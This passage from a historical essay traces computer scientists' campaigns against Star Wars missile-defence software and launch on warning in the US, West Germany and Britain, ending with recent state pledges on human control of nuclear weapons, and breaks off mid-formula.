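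Parnas answered that McCarthy was criticising something he had not read. Parnas had made the "much weaker and safer" claim that nobody could know the program had been debugged, not that it could not be written. Even the shortest exact description of what a large program does is too big for anyone to check, and no one could be sure that the specification was right.

On this account, a perfect missile defence might be in orbit without its owners being able to know that it was perfect. McCarthy's objection does not apply to that claim, but it does apply to some of the critics' stronger language. Parnas had used some of it himself when he introduced his essays as an explanation of why many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built". Lin (1985) was more careful in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in *Scientific American* that December, and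 wrote only that reliable software "may be impossible".

Peter Karp, who replied to McCarthy on the same bulletin board, probably described the critics' authority best. He conceded that theory did not rule out proving such programs correct. The useful question was how likely people were to produce software reliable enough for the purpose, given what they knew about building large systems. This was a matter of judgement, and computer professionals were among the best people to make it. Courts and governments routinely rely on such expert judgement, but it is less conclusive than a theorem, and the public would hear other experts disagree.

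### A day in Marina del Rey

The panel Parnas had left was more worried than its critics supposed. Jim Horning, a computer scientist at Digital Equipment Corporation, spent 13 August 1985 with its members in Marina del Rey, California, and wrote a long account for RISKS. He found that they "are not crazies" and already accepted much of Parnas's case. They agreed that no one could use existing techniques to write the software for the battle management design outlined in the Fletcher Report, an earlier Pentagon study. They also agreed that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and verification together would not solve the problem. They hoped to make the software manageable by changing the design.

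The members' other assumptions surprised Horning. Satellite launches alone might cost more than $500 billion, and the members believed that a budget of that size could overcome any technical obstacle. Horning thought that a shortage of first-rate people was holding back software research, and that more money would at first slow it down by turning researchers into administrators. He also told them that each tenfold increase in a program's size brings new problems, so experiments with a million lines of code would not guarantee success with ten million.

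Horning had assumed that a missile defence must be more reliable than commercial software. The panel treated reliability as a requirement it could relax to make the problem easier. Members suggested that the system would be used once at most, that individual weapons could fail, and that the system did not have to work as long as it was a credible deterrent. One member, Richard Lipton of Princeton University, asked how anyone could call the panel's proposal impossible when the panel did not yet know what it would propose. He complained that physicists would promise to improve a laser a billionfold for a few billion dollars, while software researchers would not even promise a tenfold improvement.

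Horning could not rule out that software might someday control a missile defence, but he would not have taken responsibility for producing it. He expected its builders to sacrifice reliability eventually, because unreliability is hard to detect before a system enters service and hard to fix afterwards.

### Weapons that need not cooperate

The panel reported in December that the necessary hardware and software could be developed "within the next several years". But it criticized contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating software as something to add later for less than five percent of the cost. The panel did not think anyone could build the systems the contractors had proposed. It also told the Pentagon not to expect a "magic bullet" from any single software technology.

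The panel's own solution was to make the weapons depend on each other as little as possible. In the Fletcher Report's idealised design, every weapon had information about every target. The panel instead wanted small groups of satellites that could fight on their own, under commanders who received only summaries. Without central coordination, some weapons would waste shots on missiles that others had already hit, but the panel estimated from preliminary simulations that a loosely organised defence would need only about 20 percent more shots in the boost phase. Its software would be much simpler, and a fault in one group would not spread to the others.

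The panel also relied on independence to answer doubts about testing. It accepted that no one could test a full-scale defence, but pointed out that no one had tested a full-scale nuclear attack either. Planners trust their missiles because each one works independently of the others. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, they can expect about the same proportion to hit in war. In the same way, engineers could test one group of satellites and infer how the rest would perform.

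This reply removes some of the difficulties Parnas describes in his essays, especially those that come from the system's size. But test results from one group can be safely extended to the others only if the groups fail for unrelated reasons. If every group relies on the same mistaken description of a Soviet decoy, testing them one at a time will not reveal the mistake, and they will all fail together. The panel hoped to reduce this danger by buying satellites from different manufacturers, but that protects against one company's programming errors much better than against ignorance that all the companies share.

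Parnas made a related point about defences with several layers. Suppose each of three layers stops 90 percent of what reaches it, and the Soviet Union fires 9,000 warheads. If the layers fail independently, the number that get through is

9,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 9.

Now suppose there is one chance in 20 that a shared mistake disables all three layers. The expected number becomes

0.05 × 9,000 + 0.95 × 9 ≈ 459,

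and nearly all of it comes from the shared mistake. Tests of the separate layers would still show that each one stops 90 percent.

The panel also admitted that some coordination had to remain. During midcourse, for example, the defence should stop too many warheads from converging on one area. Engineers could check the software for this only by simulation, and a simulation contains only the decoys and tactics its programmers have thought of. Henry Thompson had made the same argument about launch on warning.

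### The debates at MIT and Stanford

CPSR's Boston chapter organized a debate at MIT in October 1985 on whether the computing requirements could be met. Parnas and Weizenbaum argued that they could not, against Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, who had stayed on the panel. The national press covered the debate, as Jacky notes, so CPSR's technical case reached far more people than its newsletter did.

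*“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) reconstructs the main speeches of the debate, which Michael Dertouzos moderated. Before the main argument began, the audience laughed when Dertouzos mentioned that planners wanted "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. Computers spread across many satellites take time to exchange data, so keeping their records identical during a battle is very hard. Parnas said he wanted the kind of confidence drivers feel when they turn the ignition key. When Cohen offered the space shuttle as an example of large software that worked, Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch, but a president cannot call Moscow and ask it to delay a war.

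Seitz argued that success depended on how engineers organized the system. He said a hierarchy, like a military chain of command, was well understood and would divide the software into parts that people could build and check separately. Bowyer's *Video Review* records that Cohen hoped to make the system's size an asset, while Weizenbaum maintained that no one can write software to a specification that no one can know in advance.

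Bowyer, who used the recording to teach computing students, judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas. In his simplified version, Parnas argued that nobody could test the system and Seitz replied that somebody could build it. This is slightly unfair to the panel, whose report did include a theory of testing, but it is fair to Seitz's speech. Seitz gave good reasons to expect that a hierarchical design would be easier to build and test, but they did not show how far a president could trust the system if an enemy did something unexpected.

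A second debate at Stanford on 19 December dealt with testing more directly. Dave Caulkins of CPSR described it for the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985). Lipton proposed to do without an overall management system. Each platform would have its own sensors, weapons and computers, and would treat messages from the others only as advice. Different companies could write the software, and he joked that the KGB could write some of it. He compared the result to the American banking system, which works reasonably well although no one has ever tested it as a whole.

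Parnas answered that a collection of platforms is still a system, whatever it is called, and that the problem was too hard for any platform to do without information from the others. He told a story about a fraudulent cheque for $38,000 that carried one bank's name and another bank's magnetic code. The two banks sent it back and forth until someone noticed, long after the money had gone. Lipton replied that the banking system had not collapsed. He was right about banks, which can absorb a loss of that size and correct their procedures the next day, but a city hit by a warhead could not recover that way.

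Richard Garwin, a weapons expert, took Parnas's side that evening, although CPSR's members had criticised his plan for launching under attack. He described how the Soviet Union could fire old rockets as decoys, make the real missiles behave like them, and put a few real warheads on the decoys so that the defence could not ignore them. These tactics were an example of the problem of the unknown specification.

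### Refusing the money

Some academics went beyond criticism and refused to take part. In 1985 a pledge to accept no money from the programme began to circulate at American universities, chiefly among physicists, and several thousand scientists and engineers had signed it by 1986. *Star Wars on campus* (Becker, 1985) reports that "No Star Wars here, Harold" was scrawled across a plaza at the University of Michigan, whose president was Harold Shapiro.

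The pledge did more to damage the programme's reputation than to stop its work. National laboratories and military contractors had been doing missile defence research before the Initiative began, and they could continue without the universities. Software may have been an exception, if Horning was right that good people were scarcer than money. A boycott also could not persuade engineers such as Martin Moore, who thought that if the best people refused, worse ones would do the job.

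Parnas had a different complaint about research money. Several colleagues had told him that they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether it was honest to let the public spend so much on a hope that the researchers did not share, but said he had no expertise on that question. He then argued that the money would not produce good research anyway, because the officials who chose the projects were mostly neither successful researchers nor experienced engineers. He wanted independent scientists to manage any worthwhile research. By 1988 he was more outspoken about ethics, and subtitled his account of the affair "A Violation of Professional Responsibility".

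### The 1988 assessment and the shield that nobody built

In May 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a conclusion close to Parnas's. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, the office found a significant probability that software problems would cause a missile defence to fail catastrophically. The foundation, a conservative research institute that supported the programme, listed this finding among the critics' "incorrect assertions". Supporters could no longer treat the objection as the opinion of one consultant and a pressure group, because Congress's analysts now shared it.

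By then the programme was already short of money, as Congress had given it $3.5 billion for 1987 instead of the $5.35 billion Reagan had requested. Time reported that after seven years of research, it was clear that no system could provide the impenetrable shield he had described. Researchers had found X-ray lasers and other exotic technologies far harder to turn into practical weapons than expected. Interest moved to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for large numbers of small interceptors in orbit, each able to find and hit a missile largely by itself. This resembled Lipton's proposal at Stanford, but it was never deployed either. By 1993 the country had spent about $30 billion on the programme.

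In 2004 the United States began to install a smaller missile defence system, with interceptors in Alaska and California to stop attacks by a few missiles, and tests under favourable conditions gave mixed results, as Cimbala (2014) notes in *Review Essay (No. 21)*. Before that, an engineer at the contractor TRW had alleged that the company's software for picking out warheads performed far worse than the company reported. By Bowyer's account, a team that reviewed the programs found them well designed, provided that the Pentagon had correctly predicted which warheads and decoys an enemy would use. Parnas had said in 1985 that nobody could meet that condition.

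### How much credit the software experts earned

Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count* compares how physicists and computer experts assessed missile defence from 1949 to 2012. In the 1960s, officials easily dismissed the computer experts as pessimists. By the 1980s, their field had gained standing as a science and they sat on more Pentagon panels, so a resignation drew press attention. R&D World reports her observation that Parnas's departure finally put the software problem on the front page of the *New York Times*. A Physics World review of her book adds that such arguments began to register with the Reagan administration only after he resigned.

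The Ronald Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)*, a list of papers from the files of Jack Matlock of the National Security Council staff, includes Parnas's resignation letter and several of his essays. This shows only that someone in the White House had a copy. Cimbala's review quotes Slayton's finding that software was the main computing challenge "from the very first Defense Department studies", so Parnas publicized the problem rather than discovering it. He made it hard for officials to promise a solution without explaining how they would know it worked.

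Lasers that did not perform, a reluctant Congress and the end of the Cold War would probably have defeated the programme without him or CPSR. The software argument more clearly affected the panel's design, since Seitz and a colleague told Horning that they would not be satisfied with a recommendation that failed to address it.

### A system that works well enough

Parnas had shown that nobody could trust a missile shield to be perfect, and supporters of missile defence responded by lowering their goal. The panel did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect. Their main use would be to make Soviet planners unsure how many warheads would get through, which a mediocre defence might do. Parnas's argument was also weaker for smaller attacks. Bowyer found that people who accepted it for an attack by thousands of missiles often thought that a defence against a handful was possible. Enough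 spare interceptors might make up for undetected errors, and the enemy would have fewer decoys, though they would be just as unpredictable.

CPSR's members had many other reasons to oppose the programme, including fears that it would speed up the arms race and hand a decision about war to machines. But they had won attention by arguing that the software would fail. That argument did not depend on their other concerns, so they could not easily use it to defend them, and it gave no reason to oppose software that worked. Because Parnas and the panel both thought that a person could still release the weapons, their debates hardly touched on whether a machine should be allowed to.

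In 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld expected to deploy some defences before testing was complete. He argued that even a system that did not work properly would make an adversary hesitate. Evidence of software errors cannot rebut this argument, because Rumsfeld accepted that the system might not work properly. Parnas had already objected to such a system on strategic grounds at Stanford. He said that Americans would keep their nuclear weapons because they could not trust the defence, while the Soviet Union would have to plan as if it worked, and that the United States would not like the results.

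## Computing professionals' campaigns in West Germany and Britain

The argument that a computer error could start a nuclear war reached West Germany some months before the Strategic Defense Initiative formally began. In 1983 NATO was preparing to station Pershing II and cruise missiles there in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles, and millions of West Germans protested with petitions, marches, blockades and human chains. That summer several thousand computing specialists signed a declaration headed "Computer scientists warn of programmed nuclear war". They rejected any security policy that accepted the risk of millions of deaths, and wrote that unless they said no they would be accomplices rather than victims. FIfF-Kommunikation (2004), the magazine of an organisation that grew out of the campaign, quotes this passage. CPSR's public statements were mostly more technical than the declaration.

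### Five professors before the constitutional court

In the same year, five professors complained to West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about their government's part in an early-warning and decision system. Klaus Haefner, Jörg Siekmann and Wilhelm Steinmüller were computer scientists, and the other two were a physicist and a lawyer. They said NATO was running and extending the system on German soil so that it could answer a Soviet nuclear strike while the missiles were still in flight. Hügel (2012) reprints their press release in *Atomkrieg aus Versehen* ("Accidental Nuclear War").

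The professors reasoned that a fault in the system could set off a Western launch when nobody had attacked. The Soviet Union would then retaliate, and its warheads would fall on West Germany. The professors thought NORAD's false alarms showed that such a fault was very likely, and argued that the danger violated their constitutional rights to life, dignity and liberty. They also argued that neither people nor machines could tell a real attack from a false alarm with so few minutes of warning.

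The short flight times were at least as serious a problem for Moscow, which the Pershing II threatened. But a German court had no power over Soviet computers, so the complaint could address only half the danger.

In October 1984 the professors added more evidence, the best of which came from a scandal over the dismissal of a West German general, Günter Kießling. A parliamentary inquiry had found that the defence minister could not tell that a report on the case contained false statements, even though the responsible officers had checked it. The professors asked whether a warning system might mislead an American president in the same way. The comparison was a good reply to anyone who trusted a human in the loop to catch a system's errors.

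Other parts of the supplement were weaker. The professors cited defective Texas Instruments circuits in military equipment and President Reagan's joke into a microphone that the bombing of Russia would begin in five minutes. They also reported that a false alarm reached the middle level of decision almost every day. In the American system that level was the Threat Assessment Conference, and Hart and Goldwater had found only four of these in eighteen months. The professors may have meant the more frequent conferences below that level.

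The court refused to hear the complaint. The judges wrote that they needed more than completely vague assumptions about a danger's size and likelihood to treat it as a violation of rights. Much depended on what a foreign state would decide in unforeseeable circumstances, which a court could not reliably investigate in advance. The New York judge in the Greenham Common case had given much the same reason that year.

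Borning and other critics thought no government should rely on a warning system whose risk nobody could measure. In court, the same uncertainty counted against the complainants, because they had to show how great the danger was. The Germans had based their case on risk alone, while Clifford Johnson also had an argument about who may lawfully order a launch.

The court was willing to limit other uses of computers. In December 1983, after a wave of complaints, it stopped a planned national census and recognised citizens' right to control information about themselves. The census was the German state's own project, so judges could examine the law behind it without having to predict what Washington or Moscow would do. *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V.* (Streibl, 2009) describes the census protests as part of the climate in which computer scientists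 organised.

### A society's refusal and a new organisation

The professors had also tried to tell their colleagues about the complaint. They asked the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), West Germany's counterpart to the ACM, to enclose a notice with its journal, *Informatik-Spektrum*, as it often did for others. The GI's board refused. Some members considered this censorship, and their anger was one reason for founding a separate organisation.

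About 250 people met in Bonn on 2 June 1984 and set up the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility, known by its German initials, FIfF. They modelled it on CPSR, which Weizenbaum and Borning represented at the meeting. Christiane Floyd, a professor of software engineering in West Berlin, became the first chair. Many of the founders already belonged to peace groups in university computing departments, so FIfF had regional groups from the start.

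A newspaper report two days later, reprinted in FIfF-Kommunikation's *40 Jahre FIfF* (2024), set out the new organisation's aims. Its members wanted to show the public how the military used the results of state programmes for information technology, and to work out alternatives to military research. They also accepted responsibility for the jobs that automation was destroying. In the first newsletter, that August, the computer scientist Hans-Jörg Kreowski added state surveillance to these concerns. FIfF therefore began with a broader programme than CPSR, which had started out of concern about nuclear war.

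FIfF could inform engineers about weapons work but could do little for those who wanted to leave it. Hubert Biskup, who worked in aerospace when he joined the group in Konstanz, recalled that the Strategic Defense Initiative meant many engineers suddenly had to work on a military project. FIfF held meetings against the programme, but it could not guarantee anyone a job. Biskup also doubted that refusing to work on a technology could prevent its harmful uses.

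Weizenbaum, who had fled Berlin as a boy in 1936, remained close to FIfF, which counts him among its founding members. His appeal for computer professionals to withhold their work, which CPSR published in November 1986, began as a talk in German that July. He gave the talk at a GI conference in Karlsruhe on work and information technology, according to an editor's note in *Ohne uns geht's nicht weiter* (Weizenbaum, reprinted 2021). The other speakers came from universities, Siemens, a nuclear research centre, and institutes run by employers and unions, so many in his audience had not come to hear about weapons.

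By then the GI had become more open to the critics. In 1987 its journal printed a German version of Parnas's reasons for leaving the missile defence panel, and an article on early-warning and decision systems by Siekmann and his colleague Karl Hans Bläsius. In 1983 the board had refused to enclose a notice on the same subject. The ACM also published an article by Borning in 1987. In both countries, critics found it easier to publish an article than to win their society's support.

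### A resolution that was too political

Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, a professor at Humboldt University in East Berlin, tried to take the argument to the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), whose members came from both sides of the Cold War. He represented East Germany on its committee on computers and society. Writing in *FIfF-Kommunikation* in 2004, he recalled that IFIP's leaders asked the committee for a statement on the arms race. A small task force wrote one, but it was sent back as too political. This happened several times, because New Zealand's representative kept asking IFIP's general assembly for a resolution.

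IFIP wanted a purely professional argument. The task force's members envied the doctors, who only had to say that there would be no healing after a nuclear attack. Fuchs-Kittowski remembers that Floyd brought Parnas's point that inadequately tested software made an accidental war more likely through the Berlin Wall, giving them an equivalent argument. He says they used it in a resolution at a conference in East Berlin in December 1983. He must have merged two events in his memory, since Parnas did not join the missile defence panel until 1985. The five professors, who had made a similar argument in 1983, are a more likely source.

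The surviving text dates from an IFIP conference in Namur, Belgium, in January 1985. Fuchs-Kittowski drafted it with Vincent Brannigan of the United States, Richard Sizer of Britain and Jacques Berleur of Belgium. They wrote that early-warning systems had become "the source of new insecurity", and that the problem was "intrinsic to computer networks". They wanted national societies to inform the public, and the text ended with a call for arms control and disarmament.

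The technical part supports a narrower conclusion than the one the drafters drew. If the computers that warn of attack will always make mistakes, governments should not launch missiles in response to their warnings, but a government could accept this and keep all its weapons. By adding a call for disarmament, the drafters gave IFIP's leaders grounds to repeat their complaint. Fuchs-Kittowski gives the text but does not report a vote to adopt it.

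These contacts were with East Germans, not Soviet colleagues. East Germany did not always let Weizenbaum in. When it refused, Fuchs-Kittowski sometimes took his place at a Protestant academy in East Berlin and spoke about computers and war.

American critics seem to have learned little about Soviet computers from Soviet specialists. No Soviet false alarms were on record, so Borning had to argue from other accidents in an essay for *Breakthrough*, a book by Soviet and Western scholars. In 1983, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner more than two hours after it entered their airspace and just before it would have left, which suggested to him that their command system had problems. He also thought the Chernobyl accident and the deaths of cosmonauts indicated that complex Soviet systems failed about as often as American ones. That is a reasonable general expectation, but none of these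 cases involved a computer mistaking something harmless for a missile.

### The British case against an automatic launch

In Britain, Henry Thompson, who doubted that anyone could test a machine for launch decisions, also wrote for the public with the group Computing and Social Responsibility. Their undated article, *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, describes the medium-range missiles in Europe as recently installed, which places it in the mid-1980s. They thought both alliances had increased the pressure to automate by putting missiles within eight minutes of their targets.

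They chose examples that British readers would know, such as cash machines, the vehicle licensing computer at Swansea and the excuse that "the computer made a mistake". A billing program may be written to charge for all unpaid units. If a customer has used none, it sends a bill for £0.00. The program has followed its specification exactly in a case its designers forgot, as NORAD's program did when the moon rose.

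Thompson and the group turned these familiar objections into a rule that automatic decisions are foolhardy when designers cannot list every case and nobody can correct the system through use, failure and repair. This is more useful than a general warning about computers because it distinguishes between automatic systems. For instance, the article mentions plans for automatic trains, but these do not meet the second condition because an operator can test a train on an empty line for months.

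The rule works less well for nuclear power stations. The authors concluded that reliable automatic safety systems for reactors were impossible, "not now, not in five years, not ever". Yet a reactor can respond to doubtful readings comparatively safely by shutting down. If the alarm is false, the owner loses some electricity, so engineers can set the system to react to slight evidence. Launching missiles in response to a false alarm, by contrast, would be catastrophic.

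"Not ever" also went further than Thompson's 1985 conference paper, in which he assumed that a machine might in principle reproduce human intelligence. The article shows only that expert systems of the time could not do the job. The authors had a stronger case when they asked anyone who proposed to rely on such a system to answer these objections first.

### FIfF beside CPSR

*Forum InformatikerInnen f. Frieden & Verantwortung*, a recent description of FIfF on a fundraising site, puts its membership at about 700. That is less than a quarter of CPSR's peak membership. FIfF opened an office in Bonn in 1987 and moved to Bremen in 2001. By 2004 its membership had been falling slowly for some time, and the people who ran its board, magazine and conferences did so alongside other jobs. The magazine cost five euros, and the annual conference charged a fee.

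FIfF had closer ties to other peace groups than CPSR did. It was one of several professional peace groups that West Germans founded within a few years of each other. Doctors, teachers and psychologists formed theirs in 1982, and natural scientists in 1983. From 1985 representatives of such groups jointly published a journal, now called *Wissenschaft und Frieden* ("Science and Peace"). FIfF became one of its publishers, so it did not have to find an audience by itself.

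These ties probably helped FIfF outlast CPSR, which dissolved in 2013, and its place in the universities may have helped too. By the mid-1990s several German universities taught computing and society as part of a computer science degree, some with professors in the subject. Speakers at FIfF's tenth-anniversary conference gave their organisation part of the credit. They were judging their own work, but the GI's division for computing and society sent a greeting urging FIfF to continue acting as a political watchdog.

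FIfF had less success in changing what the profession thought about military work. In a 2004 review of the previous twenty years, two of its former officers, Ute Bernhardt and Ingo Ruhmann, wrote that many computer scientists in the 1980s had denied or played down their field's connection to the military. They wrote that the televised precision weapons of the 1991 Gulf War made this impossible, but that the discipline had hardly discussed the matter even afterwards.

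### From false alarms to target lists

Siekmann was still working on accidental nuclear war nearly forty years after he went to court over it. In 2021 he and Bläsius published *Unintended nuclear war*, an article on whether artificial intelligence could make warning systems safer against false alarms (Bläsius and Siekmann 2021). Their article in FIfF's magazine the same year, *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* ("AI in Military Early-Warning Systems"), warned that a new arms race would shorten the few minutes available to assess an alarm, so governments would want machines to do more of the work. The professors had described the same pressure in 1983. IMI, a German research group critical of the military, discusses Bläsius's list of Cold War incidents in a review and adds that there was never any guarantee that deterrence would prevent a nuclear war (IMI 2026).

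In its recent campaign on AI in conventional war, FIfF has made a different argument. In June 2024 it joined IMI and a working group against armed drones in demanding that states outlaw targeted killing assisted by systems such as Lavender as a war crime. Israel's military has used Lavender to mark people as targets in Gaza. FIfF's editors objected that many bystanders die in the resulting strikes. They also objected that such systems make killing more effective and efficient, an objection that would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

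The same issue includes a declaration, which FIfF also signed, defending "civil clauses", the rules by which some German universities refuse military research. Outsiders can see whether a university follows such a rule. An equally clear rule for Lavender is harder to write. The machine supplies names and people carry out the attacks, so requiring a human in the loop would not by itself prohibit the system.

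## What the campaigns changed

By 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had promised in some form that people would control the use of their nuclear weapons, but the United States could still launch its missiles on warning of an attack. The campaigners had wanted human control and opposed launch on warning, so they appear to have got part of what they asked for. However, governments may have had their own reasons for making these promises, and very little evidence connects them to the campaigns.

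The table grades each outcome by the evidence that campaigners helped cause it. "Documented" means participants or records connect the campaigners to the outcome. "Plausible" means the campaigners made a relevant argument at the right time, but other causes could explain the outcome. "Unsupported" means no known evidence connects them, though they may still have had influence.

| Outcome | Did the campaigners help to cause it? |
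|---|---|
| US governments said they did not rely on launch on warning, but kept the option | Unsupported |
| Soviet leaders kept officers in the Perimeter launch system | Unsupported |
| Nuclear-armed states promised human control of nuclear weapons | Unsupported |
| DARPA gave up the machine intelligence promised in Strategic Computing | Unsupported |
| The United States never built Reagan's missile shield | Plausible, as a minor cause |
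| A Pentagon panel designed its missile defence to answer doubts about software | Documented, for Parnas |
| Newspapers and Congress's analysts took up the software problem | Documented for newspapers, plausible for Congress |
| Engineers paid more attention to safety-critical software | Plausible |
| The FBI dropped a plan to expand its crime database | Plausible |
| CPSR members founded or joined later campaigns | Documented |

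### Launch on warning since the 1980s

The end of the Cold War brought the largest change. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the strategic bombers off alert, so a false alarm like those of June 1980 would no longer send their crews to start the engines. Many land-based missiles stayed ready to fire. In 1997 Robert Bell of the National Security Council staff said that President Clinton's new guidance did not rely on launch on warning, and that American forces had to be able to absorb an attack and still retaliate. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to keep the ability to launch under attack but to look for ways to reduce its role, because a surprise attack had become much less likely. The Biden administration took a similar position in its 2022 review of nuclear policy.

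The second Trump administration has not announced a change. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that there would be no formal review like Biden's. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, he called the declared policy of Trump's first term "very good". Launching on warning therefore remained an option for the president in December 2026.

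A country that does not rely on launch on warning is safer than one that does, because a president who doubts the warning can wait. Borning had argued for ending reliance on launch on warning, and on that point policy moved towards his position. But the missiles are still in fixed silos, and a president could still have only minutes to decide whether to launch them. Soviet planners could not have verified a statement that the United States did not rely on launch on warning, and Russian planners cannot either.

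These decisions show no sign of influence from the computing profession. Obama cited the lower risk of a surprise attack. Officials had objected to launch on warning since 1960, long before CPSR existed, and Clifford Johnson's lawsuits ended without a ruling on the policy. When CPSR dissolved in 2013, the closing announcement, published by the Public Sphere Project as *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, called the possibility of launch on warning "probably still pertinent".

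China may be moving towards launch on warning. Its arsenal has grown to about 600 warheads by the Pentagon's estimate, and it is developing faster warning and command systems. Outside analysts think these systems could let it launch its silo-based missiles on warning, according to bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*.

The Pentagon has long required enough nuclear weapons for "damage limitation", which means destroying most of an enemy's nuclear forces before they can launch. In the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang argue that this requirement gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis. Colby reportedly wants to give the requirement less emphasis while adding options for using tactical nuclear weapons, which Kimball and Liang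 oppose. Dropping the requirement would probably advance the campaigners' aim more than another American statement about launch on warning, because it would reduce the fear that pushes other governments to launch quickly.

### The officers in Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closer to automating retaliation than any other state is known to have, but it kept people in the system. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman recounts that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. They instead built Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s.

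The leadership has to activate Perimeter first, presumably in a crisis. Authority passes to the duty officers in Perimeter's bunker only after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command.

The officers might decide very little. They would have lost contact with their superiors, and the equipment would have indicated that the conditions for launch were met, leaving them much like Henry Thompson's operator, who pushes a button when a light comes on. But they could still refuse, and their information would include evidence of actual explosions, which a false radar echo cannot produce. Leaders who trusted Perimeter would also have less reason to launch on warning, because they could expect retaliation even if they died.

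The Western campaigners cannot take credit for Perimeter's officers, because Soviet planners decided in secret to include them. In 1987, Borning could only guess that such systems existed. Perimeter still features in Russian threats. *Debunking Trump's Claim He Rebuilt US Nuclear Arsenal*, by dpyne, calls the system semi-automated and recounts an exchange in which the former president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Trump how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be.

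### Promises of human control

Governments began to make public promises about AI and nuclear weapons in the 2020s. In January 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that states affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements that followed.

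| When | Who | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
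| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human actions |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role |

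Under the statement Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024, a computer could assess warning data alone as long as a person made the final decision. The American, British and French wording also covers the actions that inform the decision, so it should keep people involved in judging whether an attack is real. Congress addressed what happens after the president has decided. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, China did not sign a non-binding declaration that used the broader wording, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

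The governments gave up little by making these promises. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, The Edge Singapore reported. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. Two years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear whether either country had done anything to carry out the statement. China raised AI as a subject for cooperation when Trump met Xi in October 2025, but the two countries had not discussed it further by the following May, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute.

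On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies barring systems from autonomously starting a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also expressed concern that AI could shorten the time available to respond, the problem that Borning and Thompson had stressed, but it did not ask governments to allow themselves more time.

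The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of these have nuclear weapons. According to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so the other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

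France, Britain and the United States thus voted against a text that cited their own promises with approval. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control of the technology. The United States may have had the same reason here. A government can interpret its own unilateral promise as it sees fit, but a UN demand gives others grounds to check whether it complies.

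In 2026 states failed to agree on even a softer version. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met for four weeks in New York that spring, and proposals for human control had broad support at first. Cambodia's delegates argued, much as Johnson had in court, that nobody can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary and the drafters removed it. They infer that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip. The evidence for this is thin, because Russia is the only objector they name and the United States restated its own promise that month. The wording would not have taken effect anyway, because the conference ended without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball,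 2026) attributes this largely to a dispute over Iran.

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Human control is not among the points of agreement that Croucher lists in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026).

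None of these documents credits the campaigns of the 1980s. In 1958 an ACM committee had named automated launch as an undesirable use of computers, and the later campaigners kept the idea under discussion, but the recent promises have been traced back only to the 2021 commission and to concern about modern AI. Someone may still find a link to the campaigns in the commission's papers or its members' recollections.

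### A person in the loop and three minutes to decide

A state can keep all these promises and still launch on warning, because they don't restrict when a human may decide to launch. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise its targets. A president who approves a launch before the first warhead lands meets that condition, however little time there is to decide.

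The time left for a decision is roughly

*D* = *W* − *C* − *L*,

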